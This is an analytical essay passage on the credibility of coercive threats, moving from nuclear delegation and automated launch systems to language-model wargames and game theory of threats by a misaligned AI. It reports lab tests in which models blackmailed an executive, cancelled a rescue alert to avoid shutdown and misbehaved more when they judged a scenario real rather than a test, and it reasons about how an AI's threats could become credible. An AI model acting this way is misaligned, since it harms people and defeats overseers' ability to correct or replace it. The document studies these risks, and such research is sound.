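In a small dispute, using a smaller nuclear weapon reduces the harm to the target much more than it reduces the threatener's losses. In the earlier example of a nuclear strike over a ship, the threatener lost 5 directly and another 50 from foreign reactions and its leaders' own scruples. If it instead dropped a single small bomb on a remote base, and lost 1 directly and 30 from reactions and scruples, its total loss would fall from 55 to 31, which is still three times what it would lose by backing down. The harm to the target might fall from 10,000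 to 20.

The figure of 30 is a guess, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A warning shot over empty ocean might provoke a much weaker reaction. But much of the backlash would be against ending the record of non-use, and a small bomb would end it as surely as a large one. If the target still refused after the first strike, the threatener would have to decide whether to accept the consequences of a second.

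### Delegation and automation

A leader who uses brinkmanship or pretends to be mad can still back down. The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott point out that, unless a doomsday machine already exists, a leader must make a conscious choice to use nuclear weapons. The target can therefore hope that the leader will change their mind at the last moment. A leader might remove that hope by giving the decision to someone else.

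American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed commanders to launch nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. This makes provoking the United States more dangerous, because an officer might launch when the president would not. But an officer has no more reason than a president to start a nuclear war over a ship. Delegating the power would also increase the risk of an unauthorised launch in every other dispute.

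#### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which came closer to a doomsday machine. Once officials switched it on, it monitored a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the country's leaders, it treated them as dead and gave the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

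A person therefore still made the final decision. The system was meant to guarantee that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an American first strike killed its leadership, a threat that was never hard to believe. It became publicly known only after the Cold War, so it cannot have done much to frighten the West. It shows that a state was willing to automate part of a nuclear response when its survival was at stake, but not that a state would do so to win a lesser dispute.

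#### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that a state could use a similar machine to make an aggressive threat more believable, because a computer would not take into account the damage a nuclear war would do unless someone had programmed it to. Switching on the machine would commit the state to its threat, like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of Chicken.

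They tested this in three survey experiments in Britain, recording their predictions before collecting the data. Participants read that it was 2030 and Russia had invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. They first read an ambiguous threat, in which President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces and said only that Russia would be able to detect such an attack. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO attacked. In some versions, Putin kept control of the decision. In others, an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO attack.

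The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line was 35% after the ambiguous threat and 56% after an explicit one. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%.

Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would. Automation also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Russia's line from 10.9% to 20%.

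The wording had emphasised that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the difference. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore removed this language for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. In October 2024 they used the milder wording again with 117 Members of Parliament, who each read all three threats.

The threats had less effect on the MPs. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, 38.5% after the explicit threat and 39.1% after the automated one. Their average willingness to give in, on a seven-point scale, was 2.5, 2.8 and 3.0 respectively. The table compares the effect of automation in the three samples, measured against an explicit threat that Putin himself controlled.

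| Effect of automation | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made nuclear use seem likelier | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No clear effect |
| Made people readier to give in | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Made an accidental launch seem likelier | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

The theory predicts that automation makes people readier to give in because they find the threat more believable, but the MPs were readier to give in without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less confident in their estimates when they could not reason with the other side, and so chose the safer course. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought it would be easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine.

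Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the gains of 9 to 13 points meaningful but modest. Many participants did not change their views. The clearer result is that explicit threats worked better than ambiguous ones in all three samples. The experiments did not include an explicit conventional threat, so they cannot show whether a smaller threat would have worked as well.

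Explicit nuclear threats also produced a backlash among the public. They made Russia seem more dangerous, increased support for a large rise in military spending and reduced support for giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not clearly add to any of these effects, perhaps because feelings were already so strong. The MPs did not answer the questions about backlash. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a threatener may get its concession at once, while the target's extra military spending takes years to matter. A leader in a hurry might therefore ignore the backlash.

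#### Why a machine would not help much in a small dispute

The Estonian scenario involves much more than modest stakes. Russia had gone to war for territory, and Britain had a treaty obligation to defend an ally. The threat was also at least partly deterrent, since it was meant to keep NATO from doing something, although Schwartz and Horowitz note that one could also see it as pressure to abandon an existing commitment. Leaving Estonia without NATO's missiles and aircraft would have been a large concession, but Russia had an obvious reason to care about the outcome.

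A leader with little at stake would have trouble justifying switching on such a machine. Suppose the leader would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war, and the machine has a 0.1% chance of launching by mistake during the crisis. The expected loss is 10, as much as the leader would lose by giving up the ship. If there is also a 1% chance that the target refuses, perhaps because it does not believe the machine exists, the expected loss rises by 100. The target can make the same calculation and conclude that the leader never switched it on.

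A government would find it hard to prove that its automated system was running. In the experiments, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed this, but a real government would be reluctant to show its opponents the source code, which might reveal a weakness. It would also be tempted to announce a machine it did not have, since this would bring some of the benefits without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim could still work without complete proof. This seems more likely if the government is losing a war than if it has only lost a ship.

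A machine is also better suited to deterrence than to compellence. Russian sensors might recognise a missile launch, and Dead Hand was designed to detect nuclear explosions. A machine meant to get a ship back would have to launch if the ship had not been returned by a deadline, so its programmers would have to define compliance in advance. If they had counted North Korea's release of the *Pueblo*'s crew without the ship as a refusal, the machine would have started a nuclear war after the United States had got most of what it wanted.

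Fear of accidents does not necessarily help the threatener either. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest it might, because brinkmanship depends on raising the target's estimate of the risk. But if the target expects the threatener to leave the machine running after the crisis, giving up the ship would not remove the risk of being hit by mistake.

Several governments have also promised not to build anything of the kind. Schwartz and Horowitz write that China, France, Britain and the United States have made policy commitments to limit automation in nuclear decisions. They do not list Russia, the country in their scenario. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that an American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human involved in such decisions, and that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in late 2024. A government could break these promises in secret,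 but then the machine would frighten nobody. If it broke them openly, it would anger other states before it had made its demand.

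## How language models use threats in simulated crises

The automated launch system in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments only carried out an order a leader had given in advance. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can choose whether to make a threat, what to demand and whether to follow through. Researchers have tested how models make these choices by putting them in charge of imaginary countries and, in one set of tests, a company's email.

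The first results appeared in 2024 in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, for which Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries with five models. According to Discover, the same model played every country in each game. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' choices.

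Those models are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) also objected that such games were too simple to show how one side learns whether the other keeps its word.

### Payne's tournament

Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in pairs, as leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

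Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, publicly signaled what it intended to do and chose an action. The action did not have to match the signal, so Payne could measure how often each model bluffed or went further than it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital.

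In one of the seven scenarios, allies were watching to see whether the leader would back down. The others involved a race for rare minerals, a rising power challenging a declining one (in two versions), fear of a first strike, a threat to the government's survival, and a standoff like the one over Berlin. Four of the seven scenarios had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

Nuclear moves rarely made the other side step back. Payne counted 268 of them, the mildest being an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration," and opponents chose a milder action the next turn only 25% of the time. They did so after 18% of moves at or above the level of a tactical strike, meaning a limited nuclear attack on a military target. (An appendix gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14%; 5 cases would be 18%.) The models also issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that," and opponents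 stepped down after 27% of them.

Models that stepped down still did not comply. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents stepped down when nobody had made a nuclear move. The threats helped only if that was less than about a quarter of the time.

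### Why nobody gave way

Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more aggressive action each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ended the game. A model that backed down in response to a nuclear threat could therefore expect to lose territory.

The rules also rewarded using nuclear weapons over threatening to use them. A threat to destroy cities counted only as an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne found that the few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would follow through. One would expect the same of real governments, but in these simulations the scoring produced part of the effect.

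A model playing to win may not have faced a disproportionate threat, because a side lost the game if it either gave up enough territory or suffered a nuclear defeat. If these outcomes were about equally bad, the harm threatened, H, roughly equaled the loss from complying, D. The critical risk was then close to 100%, so a model should have refused unless it was almost certain that the threat was sincere.

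The scenarios' backstories also raised D. In one, Payne told the models that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that defeat would mean the imprisonment or execution of their leaders. No one demanded anything as minor as the return of a captured ship. The models' refusals therefore resemble Ukraine's refusal to capitulate more than North Korea's refusal to return the *Pueblo*.

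### Arsenals and reputations

In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against the other models, although Payne says it had 57% of the two sides' nuclear power. In one game, it wrote that it would not "initiate a nuclear spiral when conventional responses remain available." Opponents noticed its restraint and kept advancing. Payne concludes that nuclear superiority was irrelevant because the opponents did not believe GPT-5.2 would use it.

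This agrees with what Sechser and Fuhrmann found about real states, but four games are little evidence. The country with the stronger arsenal also had the weaker army, so its opponent could gain ground with conventional attacks. A fairer test would have given one side more warheads and kept everything else equal.

Claude had a more frightening reputation than GPT-5.2. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but once a game turned nuclear it escalated further than it had signaled in 60% to 70% of cases. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 explicit threats and often failed to carry them out. Opponents stepped down after 29% of Claude's 34 threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's. Claude's record affected what opponents wrote about it, and it won eight of its twelve games against other models, but its record hardly made opponents more likely to step down on the following turn.

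Believing each other's threats did not keep the models at peace. When Claude played itself, each copy rated the other as highly credible, and the game ended in seven turns. Payne takes this as a sign that credibility can speed up a conflict. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The outcome seems to have depended more on what each side expected the other to do than on how sure it was of that.

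GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when there was a deadline. It won six of its eight contests and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every one. On the last turn of the minerals scenario, it was behind and wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. The deadline raised B, the loss from letting things go, because it left no later turn in which to recover.

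The deadline may not explain the whole effect. The scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening, since they included the threat to the government's survival and the fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of these dangers.

In one of these games, Gemini made an argument closely related to the one about disproportionate threats. Near the end of the scenario about the government's survival, it had to predict what GPT-5.2 would do. It concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, because all-out nuclear war would be "economic suicide" for its opponent. It also relied on its large nuclear advantage to frighten GPT-5.2. On that turn, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. A rule that Payne had added to simulate accidents then turned the strikes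 into an attack on cities, and Gemini lost.

Gemini correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would not choose to destroy its cities, but wrongly inferred that GPT-5.2 would not use nuclear weapons at all. The target of a real state's threats can make the same mistake by dismissing the largest threat and forgetting the smaller ones.

### Accidents

Under Payne's accident rule, every nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced by an action one to three steps more aggressive. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games.

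The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents never made an action milder and that Payne's charts of the models' behaviour include them. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Accidents caused two of these wars, and only Gemini chose one deliberately. The critique also calculates from Payne's figures that even the most aggressive model acted at or above the tactical level in at most 11% of its moves, which makes the models look much less aggressive than a count of games does.

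The accidents provide a small test of brinkmanship, which works only if the shared risk frightens one side into giving way. The models knew accidents could happen because they had them, but none told its opponent that a move had been unintended. Opponents took the accidents as deliberate aggression and often responded aggressively. After one of its own accidents, Gemini wrote that it would use the "madman" impression this had created, but it won only a third of its games.

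### Do models share the nuclear taboo?

Payne reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games, and concludes that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models. The count appears to include any game that reached a tactical strike or a higher option on the list. Two of the higher options are threats against cities and involve no explosion, so some of the counted games may have contained threats but no nuclear use. Accidents could also raise a lesser threat to a level that counted as use.

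The instructions matter too. Payne told the models in the first-strike scenario that success required "decisive nuclear action." In the scenario about the government's survival, he mentioned the nuclear taboo himself and added that all options must be considered. He also gave one leader a reputation for unpredictability and a high tolerance for risk. A human player with this briefing might well have used nuclear weapons too, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

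War on the Rocks, an online journal about security, published an account of a smaller exercise whose organisers expected escalation after reading work by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues. In the exercise, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute avoided war, and they avoided it again after the organisers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players set their own agendas in both rounds.

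Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate partly because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that others will believe them, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record could therefore treat many bluffs as sincere threats. Panda and Reddie admit that nobody can be sure how such material affects models.

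*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a much larger study, reached a different result about nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models 76 short crisis scenarios, with real countries in the leading role, and asked each model to choose from five options. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers and to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

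The models seem to observe a taboo against using nuclear weapons but not against threatening to use them. It is unclear whether most of their nuclear threats were bluffs, because each scenario involved a single decision and nobody asked the models what they would do if the target refused.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Payne's 21 games, each played once, might have gone quite differently if replayed. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, since models advising China often cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

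In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) removed almost every disadvantage of using nuclear weapons. Nine models advised a country in a board game where only that country had them. A launch would eliminate the opponent and win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent did not mention civilians or ethics in the instructions, and told the models that the country's leaders expected to win. In one version, the country was so far ahead that it would have won without launching.

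Even in that version, four models launched every time when Touchent tested them in English, and a fifth did so 79% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of its runs. There was no retaliation to fear and there were no allies or trade to lose, so the only reasons not to launch were moral, and these rarely stopped most of the models. But destroying an opponent in a board game is a little like taking a piece in chess, and several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

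When models did show scruples, these were fragile and varied with language. Claude Sonnet's launches fell from 40% to zero when the whole prompt was in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Launches were also rarer when the model used moral language. In the English version where launching was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which it used words such as "civilians" and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not.

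The three studies all tested GPT-5.2, so they can be compared directly.

| Test | Situation | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision in a realistic crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Long contest with another nuclear power | Reached the tactical level in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with defeat at a fixed turn | Reached it in all 8 appearances |
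| Touchent | Board game against an unarmed opponent, already won | Launched in 30 of 30 runs |

The models' behavior varies more from one test to the next than it would if they had a real taboo against using nuclear weapons. But surveys found that people's support for a nuclear strike also depends on the details of the scenario. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table's studies, so the numbers may no longer hold.

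### Threatening to expose an affair

The threats in these wargames were about as large as threats can be, but Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found in 2025 that models could also make small, targeted ones. It gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the main version, the fictional company had told the model to promote American interests. The model then learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that the executive was having an affair.

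Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of 100 runs. In one message it said that his affair would stay confidential if he cancelled the 5 p.m. shutdown, and that his colleagues would receive the details if he did not. The blackmail rate was also 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. It was 15% for GPT-4o and 9% for Qwen3-235B, and Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him with that prompt.

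The executive would have had little reason to think this was a bluff. A model loses almost nothing by sending an email, so C is close to zero, while B is everything the model would lose by being shut down. Suppose the executive would lose 100 from exposure and 5 from postponing the shutdown. His critical risk is then 5%, and the chance that the model will send the email is surely higher. The threat was also aimed at the one person who could stop the shutdown, whereas wrecking the whole company would have harmed many people who had no say in it.

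Carrying out the threat could even have helped the model avoid being shut down. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed the executive's wife about his affair instead of blackmailing him, to cause a crisis at home that would distract him from the shutdown. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told all the employees about the affair to damage his standing.

The threat also had weaknesses. The executive could have disconnected the model before it sent anything, and if he gave in, the model would still know his secret and could make another demand. Anthropic measured how often models sent a threat, not whether anyone would have given in to one.

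In a more contrived test, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. The first two models were willing to kill someone to stay in service, at least in a story. But the executive's death would have stopped the replacement, and the tests did not examine whether a model would cause great harm that gained it nothing.

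Anthropic was open about how artificial the scenario was. Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and they deliberately blocked the honest ways of avoiding replacement. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. At the time, they knew of no such case outside the laboratory.

A simple instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Later training did better on a related test made up of fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports that training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on that test to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score there, but not in separate audits. A newer model that never blackmails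 anyone in the email scenario may therefore have better values, or may only have learned how to behave in that sort of scenario.

### Playing a part and having a goal

The models in Payne's tournament had nothing real to lose in a war, because their countries' reputations and dead existed only in the text. So their choices reflect predictions of what a leader in such a story would do, or of what would win. A misaligned AI with its own goal would have something real to lose by carrying out a threat or by backing down, and it might weigh these losses much more carefully.

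Anthropic's tests come slightly closer to this, because they involved the model's own replacement. To see how much the assigned goal mattered, Anthropic also ran the email scenario without one and described the replacement as having the same aims as the original model. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, so it had apparently been serving its assigned goal. Claude Opus 4's rate fell only to 86%. The remaining blackmail could reflect a wish to continue existing, but Anthropic thought faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up might also have contributed.

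The models may also behave differently when they think nobody is testing them. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real situation. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. The simulations could therefore understate the danger. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so it may have called the situation real without believing it.

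The language model tests also did not use real people as targets. Payne's targets were other models competing for territory, and the executive in Anthropic's test was a character in emails. Schwartz and Horowitz did test a computer's threat on real people, but that computer followed a fixed rule. None of the language model studies asked people whether they would believe a threat from an AI that could decide not to carry it out.

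## Why an AI's excessive threat could be more believable than a state's

Nobody has tested how people would respond if a misaligned AI threatened mass harm to get something small. But we can ask whether each thing that restrains a state would also restrain an AI.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the standard explanations of war between states to a conflict between AIs and people. It considers only AIs of roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger one would have no more need to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) lists reasons why an AI's threats might be easier to believe than a person's. The table separates their claims from those inferred only from the research on states.

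| What restrains a state | What happens to it for an AI | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation against its cities | Weakens, and falls on its computers instead | Goldstein and Kokotajlo for the weakening, inference for the rest |
| Voters and elites | Vanish if the AI acts alone | Inference |
| Allies and trading partners | Mostly vanish | Inference |
| Moral revulsion | Depends on the AI's training | Inference |
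| Fear | Turns into calculation | Inference |

### The constraints one by one

A state that destroys a city risks losing its own cities in retaliation. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory for people to hold hostage. Biological weapons would not harm it. The computers it runs on may be in human cities, where attacking them could kill many people.

In the example of Alice and Bob, Alice pays $500 to press her button. Suppose Bob has a button too, and will certainly use it to destroy $2,000 of her money if she presses hers. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, this has the same effect on Alice as raising the cost of her own button to $2,500. If she kept no money where Bob could reach it, his button would not deter her.

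An AI would still have something to lose, because it needs computers and electricity, and people could cut these off. For the AI, losing them all might be closer to death than to the loss of a city. But if the AI ran in many places, losing a few of them might do little harm to it, and people who relied on the same computers would hurt themselves by shutting them down.

An AI acting alone has no voters or party officials who could remove it. But Goldstein imagines AIs that pool their money, vote online and eventually form something like a government. Members of such a group could punish a leader for an empty threat, though outsiders would have trouble telling whether they would. Targets rarely study the domestic politics of a foreign democracy, and the politics of a group of AIs would be much harder to follow.

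A lone AI also has no allies to offend. Goldstein suggests giving AIs property and contract rights so that they can trade with people, because he thinks trading partners are less likely to fight. If he is right, an AI that trades with nobody has less to lose by carrying out a threat. Mass harm could still make it new enemies. A threat against something many powerful parties value gives all of them a reason to retaliate, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes, and other AIs might be among them.

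Moral revulsion would restrain an AI only as far as its training had given it scruples. The language models in the board-game experiment ranged from never launching to always launching. A misaligned AI might still have some scruples despite its bad goals, but people could not count on that. Other people's disgust would matter less to an AI that did not need their good opinion. Schwartz and Horowitz did not expect automation to weaken the norm against nuclear use, but their scenario still required a human leader to order the machine switched on, and an AI acting on its own would not need one.

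The effect of fear is harder to judge. The target of a nuclear threat can hope that a frightened leader will lose his nerve. An AI may feel no dread, but it would still weigh the danger, because being destroyed would stop it from pursuing almost any goal. Anger also makes some human threats more believable, and an AI might have no anger, or none that people would recognise.

### Losing an audience lowers both costs

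In the example of the captured ship, the state whose president had promised on television to strike would lose 85 by striking and 60 by backing down, so it would back down. Foreign governments, scruples and voters accounted for 80 of the 85. An AI that cared about none of them would lose only 5 by carrying out the same threat. If it still lost 60 by backing down, people should believe its threat.

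But 50 of that 60 was the penalty for breaking a promise to voters, and voters can't remove an AI from office for either mass killing or bluffing. That leaves a loss of 10 from backing down, mostly damage to its reputation. An AI that expected to make more threats might care enough about its reputation to carry out this one. An AI that wanted a single thing and expected no further dealings would be like Alice when she will never meet Bob again. It would lose nothing by backing down, so it would not accept even a loss of 5 to punish anyone.

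Without an audience, more bluffers will also make threats. In the earlier example of 100 governments, fear of embarrassment deterred most of the bluffers, which raised the chance that a threat was sincere from 10% to 40%. If 100 AIs in the same position had no embarrassment to fear, all of them could make the threat, and the chance would stay at 10%.

The AI may still be more believable on balance, because people have to guess what it would lose by backing down. Hardly anyone would think a government could lose more than 85 by letting a ship go, but many more might think an AI with unfamiliar goals could lose more than 5. Suppose people put the chance at one in 10,000 for the government and one in 20 for the AI. If the threatened harm is 1,000, the expected harm is 0.1 from the government and 50 from the AI. People who would lose 1 by complying should refuse the government but give in to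 the AI, unless they expect to lose more than 49 to its further demands.

A state can weaken a threat by making it bigger, because the state's own loss from carrying it out tends to grow with the harm. That loss may hardly grow for an AI that nobody can retaliate against and that doesn't care who is watching, so its threats would get stronger as they got bigger. This depends on the AI not needing the people it harms. An AI that relied on them to run power stations and make computer chips would lose more as the harm increased.

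### Promises written into a program

An AI without an audience might find another way to commit itself to a threat. Kokotajlo argues that an AI could make drastic commitments more easily than a person because it could alter its own code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, told her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. A program might be able to carry out that kind of threat, even though a toddler can't.

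Game theorists have studied what happens when players can read each other's programs. The idea goes back to *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which describes two programmers deciding whether to let each other use their disk space. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both share than if both refuse. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in the ordinary version neither shares.

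Suppose each programmer instead submits a program that makes the decision, and each program can read the other as a text file. One such program shares if the other program is identical to itself and refuses otherwise. If both programmers submit it, both share. If one submits anything else, the other's program refuses, so the programmer who switched gets at most what each would get if both refused. Neither can therefore gain by changing programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions.

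He also proved, more generally, that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves every player at or above its threat point, which is the best result it can secure when everyone else is trying to hurt it as much as possible. They do this by punishing anyone who submits a different program, even if the punishment also hurts the punisher. Subgame perfection would rule out such a punishment in an ordinary game played once, but a program carries it out anyway.

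The result is usually good news, since it shows that strangers could cooperate, but it also covers extortion. Suppose an AI can inflict a loss of 1,000 on people whatever they do, so that their threat point is −1,000. People end up above that point whether they hand over something worth 1 or something worth 900. Programs could sustain either outcome, or one in which people refuse every demand and the AI does nothing. According to *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), earlier research concentrated on the equilibria and neglected what happens when players fail to settle on the same one.

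### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo worries about this failure in agents that choose only by future consequences. Such an agent will bully anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any threat it believes, unless it has a reputation to protect. So each agent has a strong reason to commit itself before the other does.

The table shows the race between an AI and the people it threatens. The first number in each cell is the AI's gain or loss, and the second is the people's. The demand is worth 1 to each side. If the AI carried out the threat, the people would lose 1,000 and the AI would lose 5. The AI would lose nothing by backing down.

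| | People free to give in | People bound to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **AI free to back down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **AI bound to punish refusal** | 1, −1 | −5, −1,000 |

If the AI is free to back down, it will, so people refuse and nothing happens. If the AI binds itself to carrying out the threat and people find out while they are still free to choose, they give in, because losing 1 is better than losing 1,000. If people bind themselves to refusing and the AI finds out while it is still free to choose, it leaves them alone, because gaining nothing is better than losing 5. Each side therefore wants to commit first and make sure the other knows.

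The worst case is when both sides commit without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide early on to punish bullies heavily, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair request. Years later they meet and cannot avoid a war. He adds that which side committed "first" depends on what each knew about the other when it decided, not on dates. A law against giving in to AIs would not protect against an AI that had fixed its policy without knowing about the law.

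In program equilibrium, a program could read the other side's commitment before acting, so the AI's program might punish refusal unless people were already bound to refuse. This exception would prevent the disaster of both sides carrying out their commitments, but it would also give people a strong reason to bind themselves, and the AI would then gain nothing. An AI that foresaw this would be tempted to leave the exception out.

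In 2019 Kokotajlo called his claims about commitment races "vaguely stated and weakly held," though he later added that they had stood the test of time. Others think that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a solution to such races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposes one, then reports a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. It adds that the proposal might still keep a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

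People can also try to commit first. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that governments could weaken nuclear threats by declaring in advance that they will not back down, though this also risks escalation. Laws can work as commitments too. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) count company bylaws and constitutions, as well as software, among the "programs" that others can read.

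### Commitments that nobody can check

An AI can claim to have fixed its policy without having done so, just as a government can announce a doomsday machine it never built. Unless people can tell whether the claim is true, the AI can bluff. Goldstein thinks bluffs might have an unusually large effect in a conflict with AIs, because people are already so unsure of what AIs can do.

Reading the program is harder than the theory assumes. Tennenholtz's program cooperates only if the other program matches it exactly, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls such early constructions brittle. Later theorists designed programs that search for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. One such program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates with a copy of itself if it can search through long enough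 proofs.

Neither method suits a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote as rules. Duclaux and colleagues point out that outsiders can often question a model but not see inside it, or may know only which family of models it belongs to. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. This suggests that a commitment can be partly believable, though cooperation between programs is not the same as a threat against people.

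Code that people can read may still mislead them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which each player can see the other's program, and some of the resulting strategies were deceptive.

Another way to check is to run a copy of the AI and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses the case of a saver deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000. The AI could earn $50,000 for her and the company to share, or the company could have told it to steal everything. If she had no way to test the AI, she would expect theft and keep her money. If she can test a copy for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times out of six and the company cheats only 7% of the time. The company still cheats occasionally because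 she sometimes skips the test and trusts the AI anyway.

By analogy, the chance of being tested could make an AI bluff less often without stopping it entirely. The result also assumes that the AI can't tell when it is being tested, or can't change its behavior if it can. That assumption is doubtful for current models, since Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far less often when it concluded it was being tested.

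People do not always benefit from being able to read an AI. In another game that Kovařík and colleagues describe, one player normally gets 2 and the other gets 1. If the first player can see in advance what the second will do, the second can commit to a different move that reverses the payoffs, so the first player's foresight leaves it worse off. An AI that wanted people to believe its threats would therefore have a reason to let them inspect it. But people who could read an AI that well might also discover its plans early enough to stop it.

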